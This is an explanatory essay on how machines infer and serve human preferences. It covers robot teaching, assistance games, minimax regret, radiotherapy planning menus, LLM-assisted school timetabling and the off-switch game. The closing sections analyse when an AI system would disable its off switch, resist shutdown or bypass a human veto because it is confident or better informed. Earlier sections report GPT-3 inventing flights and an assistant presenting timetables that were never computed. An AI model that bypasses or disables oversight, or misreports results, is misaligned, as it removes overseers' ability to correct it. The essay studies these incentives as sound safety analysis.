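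| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |

When people who want the L aren't trying to signal anything, half of them put their first block at the side. The pragmatic robot takes this as a request for the lower shape, so it drops to 60 per cent. In this example, pragmatic reading is better on average only if more than half of people teach.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that the four combinations come in this order, allowing for ties, in every game where person and robot share a reward. The proof has three steps:

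1. The pragmatic robot is by definition the best partner for a teacher, so it does at least as well with one as the literal robot does.
2. A teacher adapts to the literal robot, so they do at least as well with it as someone who just does the task.
3. The literal robot is the best partner for someone who just does the task, so the pragmatic robot can't do better with that person.

It is therefore safer to take a teacher literally than to look for signals from someone who isn't sending any.

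They then tested both robots on the paths from the coloured-tile experiment. As expected, the pragmatic robot did worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the pragmatic robot with people who were teaching, though not significantly so in statistical terms.

Part of the explanation is that people varied. The teaching model fit better than the literal model for only 70 per cent of the people in the teaching group. In simulations, a mixture like this cut the pragmatic robot's accuracy to 90 per cent and barely changed the literal robot's. But at 90 per cent the pragmatic robot would still have outperformed the literal one, so people must have differed from the model in other ways too.

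Giving the pragmatic robot a model that predicted people's actions better didn't help. Milli and Dragan show that better predictions can even lead to worse inferences about people's goals. A model may improve by predicting more accurately how often people take an action that already reveals their goal. That added accuracy doesn't help the robot infer the goal, and the same model may be worse at interpreting ambiguous actions.

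Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, and so gives them more control over the result, even if its model of them is inaccurate. The block example supports this, since no action will get people the lower shape from a literal robot, while anyone who knows how a pragmatic robot interprets their actions can get either shape.

This reply is most convincing when someone uses the same machine often enough to learn how it reacts. It is weaker for a first-time user, because a robot that responds strongly to deliberate signals also does so to accidental ones. Lazarski and Fisac tested their method only on the block example, without human participants, so it is unclear how quickly people would learn to control such a robot.

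### Training the teacher

Milli and Dragan suggest building simpler robots that people find easier to teach, instead of making robots more pragmatic. People may still need some training. Zhu, Sun and Howard (2024) report in *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* that novices find it hard to teach robots by demonstration. Training improved their teaching by about 79 per cent on average, measured by how accurately the robot performed the skill, and by about 64 per cent for skills the training had not covered.

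*Training Humans to Teach Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2026) describes a later experiment by the same group, involving 20 people with no knowledge of robotics. Ten practised with a headset that displayed the path, grip and speed to aim for, and the other ten had the same amount of practice without this guidance. Everyone then gave 30 unaided demonstrations of each task, and the researchers trained a robot on each person's demonstrations separately.

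| Task | Advantage of trained teachers in robot success (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Lifting blocks | 63 |
| Putting two objects in a bowl in order | 55 |
| Reaching around an obstacle, two months later | 24 |
| Picking up fruit, two months later | 39 |

The researchers checked that all the demonstrations completed the task, so the trained group was better at teaching it, not just at doing it. These robots copied movements rather than inferring preferences, so the results may not carry over to teaching a trade-off.

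These studies show that good teaching depends on the learner. In simulations, Sun and colleagues found that varying the path, grip or timing between demonstrations cut the robot's success rate by 70 percentage points on average, so this robot learned best from repetition. People in the coloured-tile experiment instead added variety to help a human partner. People therefore need to know what kind of learner they are teaching, and a machine's designers should tell them.

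### The limits of computation

Even when the person and the machine cooperate, the best pair of strategies can be very hard to find, because the person's best action depends on how the machine will interpret it, and the machine's best interpretation depends on how the person chooses actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simplified the problem by converting it into a planning problem for a single decision-maker, which is possible because the goal is the only thing the person knows that the machine doesn't. But each action in the new problem specifies what the person would do under every possible goal, so the number of actions grows exponentially with the number of goals.

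*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) removed this exponential growth by using the fact that the person has full information. Its method also works for people who are not perfectly rational. However, nobody knows an efficient method that exactly solves every problem of planning under uncertainty.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a simpler game with many short rounds. In each round, the person has a preference and acts, the machine sees the action and responds, and both receive the reward. Even in this game, ten preferences and ten actions for each player give 10²⁰ pairs of strategies to compare.

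The algorithm avoids comparing all the possible strategies. It treats the machine's strategy as a dictionary that lists a response to each of the person's actions. Once the dictionary is fixed, the person's best action for each preference is easy to work out, so the algorithm only has to find a good dictionary. Each new entry tends to add less than the one before, because the person may already have a good way to get what they want. Existing methods can use these diminishing returns to achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible result.

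To reach this level together, the person changes strategy rarely and the machine adapts quickly. Over T rounds, their total shortfall from the 63 per cent benchmark grows roughly as T^(3/4) at most, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Cutting the guaranteed average shortfall to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. If the two agree on a code beforehand, the total grows roughly as T^(1/2), and the same reduction takes about 100 times as many rounds.

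The proof that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63 per cent assumes that RP ≠ NP, which means that randomised algorithms can't quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe this. The limit applies to the hardest games, and easier ones, such as the block example, can be solved exactly.

The positive result also relies on strong assumptions. The person has to follow an algorithm too, and the machine has to see the reward after every round. A school district might not know how well a timetable works until families have lived with it for a year. The proof doesn't cover long tasks in which the person's preference stays the same, such as building a house.

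### AssistanceZero

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tackles a task of that kind, without a guarantee of the best result. In its version of the building game Minecraft, a person and an assistant build a house together on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 spaces, but only the person can see the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies of assistance games. Each correct change earns a point and each wrong one loses a point.

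PPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, barely worked. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The best of several versions built only 7 per cent of the house.

AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. One neural network predicts which block belongs in each space and what the person will do next. The assistant uses these predictions to simulate the results of different actions and choose one, much as a chess program does. With the same simulated person, it built 27 per cent of the house. Simulating actions mattered mainly during training, because the finished assistant did just as well without it.

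The assistant also needs a model of how the person makes choices. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models, and the assistants trained with simulated people who played almost perfectly did worst. The best models combined planning with imitation of real players, using 18 recorded sessions from five people. An experienced player was helping in half of these sessions, so the models could learn some of the ways people act around a helper without a built-in assumption that people teach deliberately.

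The table shows the results with the simulated person that the researchers chose for their main experiments.

| Assistant | Building actions by the person | Share of house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict what a person would do | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also trained to copy an expert helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen real people then built a house alone and with three assistants, in random order. On a five-point scale, they gave AssistanceZero an average helpfulness rating of 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that copied an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it would remove others like them.

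Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with an assistant trained by full reinforcement learning from human feedback, because that method was hard to apply to the game. They suggest training chatbots in a similar way, with one language model simulating the person, as in REVOIR, and another judging whether the task is complete.

That would require a large collection of realistic goals, which the Minecraft assistant got from houses other people had built. The participants also had a plan of the finished house to follow, so they always knew what they wanted. A superintendent who is still deciding how much disruption to accept would be harder to help, because the assistant would have to learn a goal that is not yet settled.

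## Computing the options and showing them to people

Even after questions and teaching, the learner is rarely certain what someone wants, but it eventually has to recommend something. It can compute one recommendation that allows for the remaining doubt, or several good options for people to choose from.

### Two rules for an uncertain weight

The timetable learner has so far maximised expected utility, averaged over the possible weights. Another rule, *minimax regret*, is based on the worst case. An option's regret under a given weight is how far its utility falls short of the best option's. The rule picks the option whose largest regret, across all the weights still possible, is smallest.

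Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, proposed this rule for software that makes recommendations. Regret here measures how much a person could lose because the software doesn't know their preferences. They point out that it has nothing to do with anyone's feelings.

| Timetable | Regret if w = 0.2 | Regret if w = 0.5 | Regret if w = 0.8 | Average regret | Largest regret |
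|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.2 |
| C | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.6 |

The option with the highest expected utility is always the one with the lowest average regret. The two rules therefore differ only in whether they use an option's average regret or its worst regret. Both pick B at the start.

The two rules disagree after the superintendent says that A is better than C. With a β of 5, this answer cuts A's average regret to about 0.05 while B's stays at 0.13, so expected utility favours A. But w still has a 3 per cent chance of being 0.2, in which case A's regret would be 0.6. A regret rule that still allows all three weights therefore still selects B.

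A regret-based system can instead treat the answer as a constraint. If the superintendent never makes mistakes, preferring A to C rules out any weight below 0.5. A's largest regret is then only 0.1, so this rule picks A too. However, a single mistaken answer could permanently rule out the true weight. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) guards against this with a margin of error. The answer "A" then shows only that A is not worse than C by more than the margin. If w is 0.2, A is worse than C by 0.6, so a margin of 0.6 or more would not rule out that weight.

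### Which rule to use

Expected utility needs probabilities, and Boutilier and colleagues argue that it is often hard to find reasonable ones for a wide range of users. Upper and lower bounds are easier to get. Minimax regret also guarantees a limit on how much users can lose compared with the best choice. Boutilier and colleagues report that some clients of automated purchasing systems wanted such a limit and objected to leaving "money on the table" even when that was unlikely. A school district that will use its timetable for years may want the same guarantee.

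The usual objection is that the rule is too cautious. It gives w = 0.2 the same influence whether its probability is 33 per cent or 3 per cent. Its choice between two options can also depend on a third that it doesn't pick. Suppose the superintendent's answer has ruled out 0.2, so the rule picks A. Someone then adds timetable E, with a savings score of 0.45 and a stability score of 1. E would be the best timetable if w were 0.5, so A's largest regret rises from 0.1 to 0.225. B's largest regret is still 0.2 and E's is 0.24, so the rule switches from A to B. Adding an option can't reorder the others under expected utility.

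Expected utility and minimax regret are both sensitive to the scale of the utilities, a problem that Boutilier raised for expected utility in an earlier paper. In the original example, stretching the scale for w = 0.8 by a factor of more than 2.5 changes the expected-utility choice from B to A. The minimax-regret choice changes in the same way when the factor is more than 3.

It makes sense to calculate both. If they agree, the district can be fairly comfortable with the recommendation. If they disagree, as they do after "A over C", officials should know that A is better on average but could turn out much worse, and it may be worth asking another question.

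Minimax regret can also determine when to stop asking. *RIGA* (2023) describes the standard procedure of asking until the largest regret of the best option falls below a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.25, the district would choose B without asking anything. With a tolerance of 0.15, it would ask "A or C?" once, treat the answer as accurate, and stop. Unlike the value of information, this rule leaves out the burden of asking, so whoever sets the tolerance has to consider it.

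### Searching billions of timetables

A table works for three timetables but not for 3.5 billion. Expected utility is the easier rule to apply at that scale because, with an additive formula, a timetable's average utility over the possible weights equals its utility at the average weight. The computer can therefore run one ordinary search with w set to that average, which is 0.5, or 0.68 after the superintendent's answer.

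Minimax regret requires comparing each timetable with every rival under every possible weight. Boutilier and colleagues use integer programming, a family of methods that can find the best solution without listing all the others. One of their procedures works roughly like this:

1. Start with a short list of challenges, each consisting of a rival timetable and a possible weight.
2. Find the timetable whose largest regret against the list is smallest.
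3. Search for the rival and weight that would make this timetable fall furthest short, and add them to the list.
4. Repeat until the search finds no worse challenge.

The additive formula also keeps the number of questions manageable. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if we assume only that people never consider more of a goal to be worse, the information needed to find the best outcome, even for two people, could grow exponentially with the number of goals.

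Zilberstein and colleagues applied an additive formula to the allocation of donor hearts in the United States. They asked people to compare overall results, such as deaths on the waiting list and survival after a transplant, rather than choose which of two patients should get an organ, as people in earlier studies often did. Each person answered about 40 questions. A computer then found a policy that would achieve the results people preferred. This policy achieved 95 per cent of the utility possible with hindsight, compared with 66 per cent for the current policy.

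These percentages show that the search worked, but not that the utility function was right, because the same function produced the scores. Some separate evidence supports the function, since language models that also had people's written explanations predicted their answers no better than the additive formula did.

For a school district, the equivalent would be to ask the superintendent how much disruption a given saving justifies, instead of whether one school should move rather than another. The superintendent can answer the first question without knowing how bus routes connect the schools.

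### Pareto-optimal options

The computer can also narrow the options without knowing the weight. An option is *Pareto-optimal* if no other feasible option is better on one goal without being worse on another. A, B and C are all Pareto-optimal. A timetable that scored 0.5 on both savings and stability would not be, because B scores 0.6 on both. The district can discard such a timetable whatever w is, as long as it cares only about savings and stability.

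A menu of the remaining options shows people what they would give up for each improvement. Moving from A to B gives up 0.4 of savings for 0.6 of stability, and moving from B to C gives up 0.6 of savings for another 0.4 of stability. A superintendent who can't put a weight on each goal may still know whether each exchange is worthwhile.

Building a menu by running the search with many different weights can miss good compromises. Suppose B scored only 0.45 on both goals. It would still be Pareto-optimal, since A has worse stability and C has worse savings. But either A or C would have a utility of at least 0.5 at every weight, so B would never reach the menu, even though a committee that disliked extremes might have chosen it. The computer can find such options by setting a minimum for one goal and maximising the other, for example by looking for the greatest savings with a stability score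 of at least 0.4.

### Radiotherapy planning

Radiotherapy has used menus of this kind for years. Radiation that kills a tumour can also harm the organs around it, so a treatment plan is usually a compromise. A physician normally writes a prescription, and a specialist called a dosimetrist turns it into a plan. The dosimetrist has to settle conflicts that the physician didn't foresee, and the physician may not see the plan until it is finished.

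*Multi-criteria optimization methods in radiation therapy planning* (Craft, 2013) reviews an alternative, Pareto surface navigation, which lets clinicians explore the trade-offs for each patient. The software first calculates a set of Pareto-optimal plans, typically about four for each goal. Each goal has a slider, and when a physician moves one to protect the bladder, the screen immediately shows how the dose changes elsewhere. The software can do this quickly because it blends plans it has already calculated. Timetables can't be blended this way because a school has to start at one of the permitted times, so a slider for timetables would need a new search or a much larger stored menu.

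In *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians*, Müller, Shih and colleagues (2017) tested what happens when physicians move the sliders themselves, using the records of 22 patients already treated at Massachusetts General Hospital. The physicians made new plans without seeing the old ones, and two weeks later compared each patient's two plans without knowing which was which.

| | Prostate cancer (10 patients) | Brain tumours (12 patients) |
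|---|---|---|
| Physician's time, usual process | about 7 min | 20–25 min |
| Physician's time with sliders, first half of cases | 13 min | 17 min |
| Physician's time with sliders, second half of cases | 7 min | 15 min |
| Dosimetrist's time saved on compromises | 10 min | 45 min |
| Physician preferred own plan | 2 | 3 |
| Physician preferred dosimetrist's plan | 6 | 6 |
| No preference | 2 | 3 |

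The times for the usual process are estimates from staff interviews. The dosimetrists had also used sliders for the original plans, so the study tests who should move the sliders, not whether sliders help.

Surprisingly, physicians more often preferred the dosimetrists' plans to their own, although the difference was not statistically significant and they considered every plan acceptable. Müller and colleagues suggest that the dosimetrists were experienced and knew what their physicians liked. But a second physician, who had not made any of the plans, favoured the physician's prostate plans by five to three. One choice from a menu is therefore weak evidence of what a person wants, particularly when all the options are good.

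The physicians did say they understood the trade-offs better after using the sliders. In one brain tumour case, the physician prioritised better coverage of the tumour over a supposedly hard limit on the dose to the brainstem. Dosimetrists usually respect such limits, so the usual process might never have revealed that the physician was willing to relax this one.

Other studies compare planning with and without menus. In *Multicriteria optimization achieves superior normal tissue sparing in volumetric modulated arc therapy*, which covers stomach cancer, the median hands-on planning time was 37.3 minutes with a menu and 90.8 without. The plans met the clinical requirements either way, although the menu plans gave the tumour a slightly less even dose. In *Multicriteria optimization enables less experienced planners to efficiently produce high quality treatment plans*, Kierkels, Visser and colleagues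 (2015) tested the approach with novice planners and 20 head and neck cancer patients and reached a similarly positive conclusion.

*A new strategy for volumetric-modulated arc therapy planning* (2018) reports that choosing from a menu is still demanding for physicians with little experience of the trade-offs. A menu may be unnecessary when the priorities are well established. In *Toward Fully Automated Multicriterial Plan Generation* (2013), a computer produced plans for head and neck cancer without anyone choosing from a menu, and clinicians preferred them to dosimetrists' manual plans in 97 per cent of cases. The study didn't compare the automatic plans with ones physicians had chosen from a menu, so it is unclear which would be better.

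### Decision-oriented dialogue

Sliders suit people who already think in terms of doses or bus costs, but a parent is more likely to say that mornings are hard. Lin and colleagues gave an early formal description of *decision-oriented dialogue*, in which a machine helps such people through conversation. The aim is to maximise the quality of the final decision minus a penalty for all the messages, so the stopping rule for questions also applies to the assistant's explanations and proposals.

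They built three tasks in which the best decision was known:

- In *assignment*, two partners match eight reviewers to eight papers. Each sees only about 40 per cent of the scores for how well they fit.
- In *planning*, an assistant with a database of places helps a traveller choose three to visit. Only the traveller knows their budget and preferences.
- In *mediation*, an assistant finds flights for two people who want to arrive at about the same time. They can talk only to the assistant, which can't see their personal calendars.

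On a scale where the worst decision scores 0 and the best 100, pairs of people averaged about 90 in the first two tasks and nearly 100 in the third. The researchers then had 13 people work with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from before ChatGPT, in 77 conversations. These conversations were longer than those between two people and led to worse decisions. GPT-3 asked vague questions such as whether the user had any other preferences, invented flights, and ignored people who repeatedly said they could not fly on a Friday. In mediation, it sometimes made a proposal after consulting only one of the two travellers.

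GPT-3 not only conversed poorly but also failed at the calculation, even when it had the relevant information. In another test, it received a whole conversation between two people except for the final proposal, and it still chose a worse proposal than they had. Lin and colleagues suggested giving language models separate tools for the calculation.

### A parent changes course

Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin's 2026 study of school timetables uses this arrangement. A language model talks to the person and adjusts a mathematical model, and a conventional program searches for the best timetable. The study covered ten San Francisco schools, each of which could start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30, giving 59,049 possible timetables. The real project covered the whole district and used a spreadsheet.

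Language models also simulated the people. In one conversation, a simulated parent at Ortega, a preschool, wanted it to start as early as possible. The parent's hidden utility function assigned 0.252 to a 7:50 start and 0.126 to an 8:40 start. It added 0.416 if school start times changed by no more than 11.5 minutes on average, and 0.332 if no more than 2,500 students started at the same time.

| Timetable | Ortega's start | Average change (minutes) | Most students starting at once | Parent's utility |
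|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening proposal | 9:30 | 8.5 | 2,565 | 0.416 |
| Parent asks for the earliest start | 7:50 | 19.5 | 2,453 | 0.584 |
| Parent accepts the middle start | 8:40 | 11.5 | 2,565 | 0.542 |
| Parent asks for less disruption and less crowding | 9:30 | 11.5 | 2,453 | 0.748 |

The last timetable was the best possible for this parent, even though Ortega started at the latest time. No single request would have been enough to identify it. The parent had to see how an early start would affect the other schools before giving up the idea.

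When the parent asked for a couple of options, the assistant presented the same timetable twice under different headings. Unlike a real person, the parent had a scoring tool that rated each timetable and instructions to continue until the score reached its maximum. A real parent might have stopped at 8:40, or might have formed preferences during the conversation instead of discovering fixed ones.

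### Results from 436 simulated stakeholders

Drossman and colleagues created 109 utility functions, each with a different best timetable. They combined each function with two ways of talking, vague or precise, and two kinds of scoring tool. One tool showed only whether a timetable was the best possible, and the other also showed which wishes it met. This produced 436 simulated parents, principals, administrators and transport coordinators. Each talked to eight versions of the assistant, for a total of 3,488 conversations.

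The table shows the results for the most structured version of the assistant. The average score is the utility people got as a share of the most they could have got.

| | Average score | Found a best timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Opening proposal | 0.56 | 8.3% |
| Single exchange | 0.70 | 16.7% |
| Single exchange, with instructions to say everything at once | 0.75 | 26.3% |
| Conversation | 0.93 | 65.1% |

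People in the single exchange may have held information back because they expected to say more later. The third row shows the results when they were told to share everything, which helped but closed only about a fifth of the gap. In conversation, precise speakers found a best timetable 73.4 per cent of the time and vague speakers 56.9 per cent. Even the vague speakers did far better than precise speakers who tried to say everything at once, who found one 33.5 per cent of the time.

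The conversation figures probably overstate how well real people would do. The scoring tool helped the simulated stakeholders recognise a good timetable, and the researchers counted the best timetable that came up at any point. The success rate was 44 per cent when the stakeholders spoke vaguely and their tool returned only yes or no.

### Why checked tools beat free-form code

An assistant can change the mathematical model by writing its own code or by using a fixed set of tools that programmers checked in advance. Drossman and colleagues compared four designs, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

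| Design | Average score | Found a best timetable | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted chatbot that writes its own code | 0.81 | 31.4% | 8.8 |
| Code, with a description of the problem | 0.84 | 50.2% | 6.3 |
| The same, with results as a readable timetable | 0.88 | 54.8% | 6.1 |
| Checked tools instead of code, with the description and readable results | 0.93 | 65.1% | 6.5 |

The unassisted chatbot had to learn about the schools from the user. It often tested timetables one at a time instead of setting up a search, which is barely workable with ten schools and impractical with a hundred. The design that included the description brought the largest improvement, but it also used a different programming language and ran the search program automatically, so the description may not account for all of the improvement.

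Readable results prevented another kind of error. When the search program returned a list of raw values instead, the assistant sometimes misread it and presented a timetable that the program had never produced, and people responded to that timetable.

The fourth design could do only four things to the model: fix or forbid a school's start time, change the weight on a goal, set a limit on a goal, and remove an earlier constraint. These tools prevented errors that people had little chance of noticing. In one conversation, an assistant that wrote code suggested leaving some schools without a start time to show a simulated middle school principal how tight the timetable was. The principal agreed, and the assistant wrote code that exempted one preschool from the rule that every school must have a start time, which made the timetable useless.

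The tools offered no way to remove that rule. The same principal asked the fourth assistant for a 9:30 start and less disruption elsewhere. The assistant reported that the average change could not go below 16 minutes and suggested relaxing the limit or trying an earlier start.

The advantage of the structured design shrank with newer models, though not steadily.

| Model | Checked tools: found a best timetable | Unassisted chatbot: found a best timetable | Gap (percentage points) | Lead in average score |
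|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 34.4% | 11.0% | 23.4 | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.1% | 31.4% | 33.7 | 14.8% |
| GPT-5 | 63.3% | 44.7% | 18.6 | 5.7% |

GPT-5 searched more systematically without help. It gained nothing from the structured design compared with GPT-4.1, perhaps because the researchers had written the instructions and tools for the older model. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and later models may have narrowed the gap further. But ten schools is an easy case for a chatbot that tries timetables one by one, so the tools could matter more for a whole district.

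Checked tools also limit what people can ask for. None of the four let people demand that schools in poorer areas bear no more than their share of the disruption, the kind of objection that arose in Boston. An assistant that writes code could add such a measure, but the person asking for it probably couldn't tell whether the code was right. It would be safer for the assistant to say that the request is outside its tools and pass it to a human modeller, who can build and check a new tool.

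## Giving the machine a reason to defer to people

If a program can put a timetable into effect by itself, people need to be able to stop it. *Deference* means leaving a choice to a person, or letting a person correct the machine or shut it down. Designers can build a machine that defers when it calculates that doing so will lead to a better result, or they can impose deference as a rule.

Designers have to build deference into a machine deliberately because almost any goal gives the machine a reason to stay switched on. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent for coffee. It can't fetch the coffee "if you're dead", so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it has no survival instinct.

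### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues study when a robot would leave its off switch alone. The game is a very small assistance game, in which the robot moves first and has three choices:

- act at once and bypass the person, for example by disabling the switch;
- announce the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the robot off;
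- switch itself off, which is worth zero.

The argument for waiting assumes that the robot's only goal is to satisfy the person's preferences, that it is unsure what those are, and that the person knows them better than it does. The person will therefore allow the action if it is good for them and press the switch if it is bad. The robot loses nothing by waiting, and it gains whenever the person stops a harmful action that it would otherwise have taken.

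Suppose a timetabling program is evaluating a new timetable. The change is worth +10 to the district if families can adapt to it, and −20 if they can't. The program can publish it, drop it, or show it to the superintendent and accept a veto.

| | Program 60% sure the change is good | Program 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | −2 | 8.5 |
| Drop it | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a superintendent who never errs | 6 | 9.5 |
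| Defer to one who errs one time in ten | 4.6 | 8.45 |

With a 60 per cent chance of success, publishing is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. An infallible superintendent would approve the good changes and block the bad ones, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. A superintendent who errs one time in ten would approve 90 per cent of the good changes and 10 per cent of the bad ones. Deferring is then worth 5.4 − 0.8 = 4.6, which is still much better than either alternative.

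Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better when the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A veto gives the robot information, just as the answer to a clarifying question would, and free information can't make a well-made decision worse on average.

The veto has this value only because it depends on what the person wants. If the switch went off at random half the time, waiting would be worth −1 in the 60 per cent case, halfway between the values of publishing and dropping the change, so the program would do better to drop the change. A machine that treats a shutdown as a random accident therefore has no reason to protect its switch.

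The incentive also depends on how unsure the machine is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a formula for a robot whose belief about an action's worth follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

incentive to wait = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × chance of a correction

Responsiveness is how much more likely, on average, the person becomes to allow the action as its worth rises. A correction is any decision by the person that overrules the robot's best guess. The last term is the value that corrections would lose if they were random. If μ is 5 and the person never errs, the incentive is about 0.4 when σ is 5, 2.0 when σ is 10, and 5.7 when σ is 20.

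None of this applies to a machine with a competing goal. If a program assigned publishing a value of 10 regardless of what families thought, the expected value would be 10 for publishing and only 6 for waiting, so the program would bypass the superintendent.

### When the person makes mistakes

In the 95 per cent column, the program no longer has a reason to defer to a fallible superintendent, because publishing is worth 8.5 and deferring 8.45. The superintendent objects to nine bad changes in ten but also to one good change in ten, so by Bayes' rule an objection lowers the program's confidence only from 95 to about 68 per cent. Publishing is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above two thirds, so the program would still want to publish after an objection and gains nothing by giving the superintendent a veto.

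The change happens when the program is about 94.7 per cent sure. That threshold would be 99.5 per cent if the superintendent erred one time in a hundred, and 89 per cent if they erred one time in five. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) describes the same weakness, in which a robot has less incentive to defer when it is too certain of what someone wants and knows them to be irrational.

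People may make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a logistic choice rule like the one for comparing timetables. Under this rule, a superintendent who wrongly blocks 10 per cent of the changes worth +10 would wrongly approve only about 1 per cent of those worth −20. This raises the limit only to 95.2 per cent, because when the program is 95 per cent sure, nearly all the loss from the superintendent's errors comes from blocking good changes. Showing the superintendent clearly why a change is good would help more than adding warnings about what might go wrong.

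Sometimes a machine shouldn't defer to people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should drive there safely, and offering the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. This argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, because it depends on the toddler's difficulty in judging the driving.

If the program's 95 per cent is accurate, bypassing the superintendent is slightly better for the district too, by 0.05 on average, so human error alone is a fairly weak objection to the argument. The danger is that the 95 per cent may be wrong. If changes that the program rates this highly are in fact good only 60 per cent of the time, publishing is worth −2 and deferring is worth 4.6, so bypassing the superintendent leaves the district 6.6 worse off on average.

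### When the machine's beliefs are wrong

The proof assumes that the robot starts with the right probabilities. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes this explicit by adding a move in which Nature picks the action's value from a probability distribution that both players know. Outside the game, a designer has to supply the probabilities and may get them wrong. In the block-building example, when a literal robot started with too low a probability for the right shape, the person had no way to get that shape built.

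Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, has pressed this objection. The worst case is a set of hypotheses that omits the true goal. Suppose the program's hypotheses include only savings and later high school starts, with various weightings of the two, and the new timetable is good under every weighting. The program then assigns a probability of one to the change being good. If the superintendent objects because of the disruption to families, which the hypotheses leave out, the program can only treat the objection as a mistake. Further objections would have no effect, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero.

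A partial remedy is for the program to reserve some probability that a change is bad for a reason its model leaves out. If that probability is 1 per cent, one objection lowers the program's confidence in the change from 99 to about 92 per cent, and a second lowers it to 55, which is low enough for the program to drop the change. However, this assumes that the second objection is independent of the first. The program might reasonably give little weight to a superintendent who repeats the same complaint, even if the complaint is correct.

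Designers could also make the machine less sure than its evidence warrants. This strengthens its incentive to wait, but it made a robot less useful in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. The robot was built for a customer it didn't know and got a noisy indication of what the customer wanted. It created the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and less as the designers added doubt.

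The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. A veto can block a bad proposal but can't improve it. A program that treats everything it has learned about the district as uncertain may propose one poor timetable after another from the 3.5 billion available, and the superintendent can only keep refusing them. The simulations suggest that the loss from this remedy grows as the machine's decisions become more complex.

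### When the two know different things

In practice, the superintendent and the program each have information that the other lacks, although the example so far has assumed that the superintendent knows everything that determines whether a change is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to explain why even a robot with exact information about someone's preferences would need an off switch, because it could lack a crucial fact and choose something that the person knows to be disastrous. Even if the program had the exact trade-off weight, it might have no record that a bridge on several bus routes is about to close.

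Andrew Garber and colleagues have studied the opposite problem, in which the machine has information that the person lacks. Suppose the program has travel data that puts the chance that the change is good at 95 per cent. The superintendent hasn't seen the data and puts the chance at 60 per cent. At 60 per cent, publishing has an expected value of −2, so the superintendent should refuse. The program can predict this refusal, so it calculates an expected value of 0 for waiting and 8.5 for publishing. It therefore has a reason to bypass the superintendent, even though they share the same goal and the superintendent has reasoned correctly.

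If the program shared its data, a superintendent who studied it and also reached 95 per cent confidence would approve the change, so the program would not need to bypass the superintendent. This works for a table of journey times but less well for a conclusion drawn from millions of records that nobody can read. The superintendent then has to take the program's confidence on trust, even though a program with a faulty model would be just as confident.

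### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn what the person wants only from their decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider this an important limitation. If the robot had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself.

Suppose the program is 60 per cent sure and could run a survey of families that gives the right answer 19 times in 20. If it blocked the superintendent's veto and followed the survey, it could expect 0.6 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.05 × 20 = 5.3, compared with 4.6 from deferring. Asking for the superintendent's opinion as well would never change the decision, because the more reliable survey would outweigh it whenever the two disagreed. The program is unsure and the superintendent is well informed, as the argument requires, but the program does better without the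 veto.

This example shows a more general difficulty, which critics call the problem of fully updated deference. A machine that defers because it is unsure has a reason to learn, but learning weakens its reason to defer. An infallible superintendent's veto is worth 6 when the program is 60 per cent sure, 1 when it is 95 per cent sure, and 0.2 when it is 99 per cent sure. The game has no penalty for waiting, but if getting the superintendent's attention reduced the payoff by 0.3, the program would stop consulting even an infallible one before it was 99 per cent sure.

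Defenders of the argument can reply that this is how it should work. People accept the judgement of a doctor or an accountant who knows their circumstances, and a machine that has learned what they want no longer needs supervision. If the machine's model is sound, they are right, and insisting on a veto would only make people worse off.

But the machine can become just as certain when its model of how people choose is wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that behaviour alone can't expose this error, so more data may only make the machine more certain of the wrong goal. It then loses its reason to defer just when people most need to correct it, and it can't distinguish this case from successful learning using its own calculations.

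### How general is the result?

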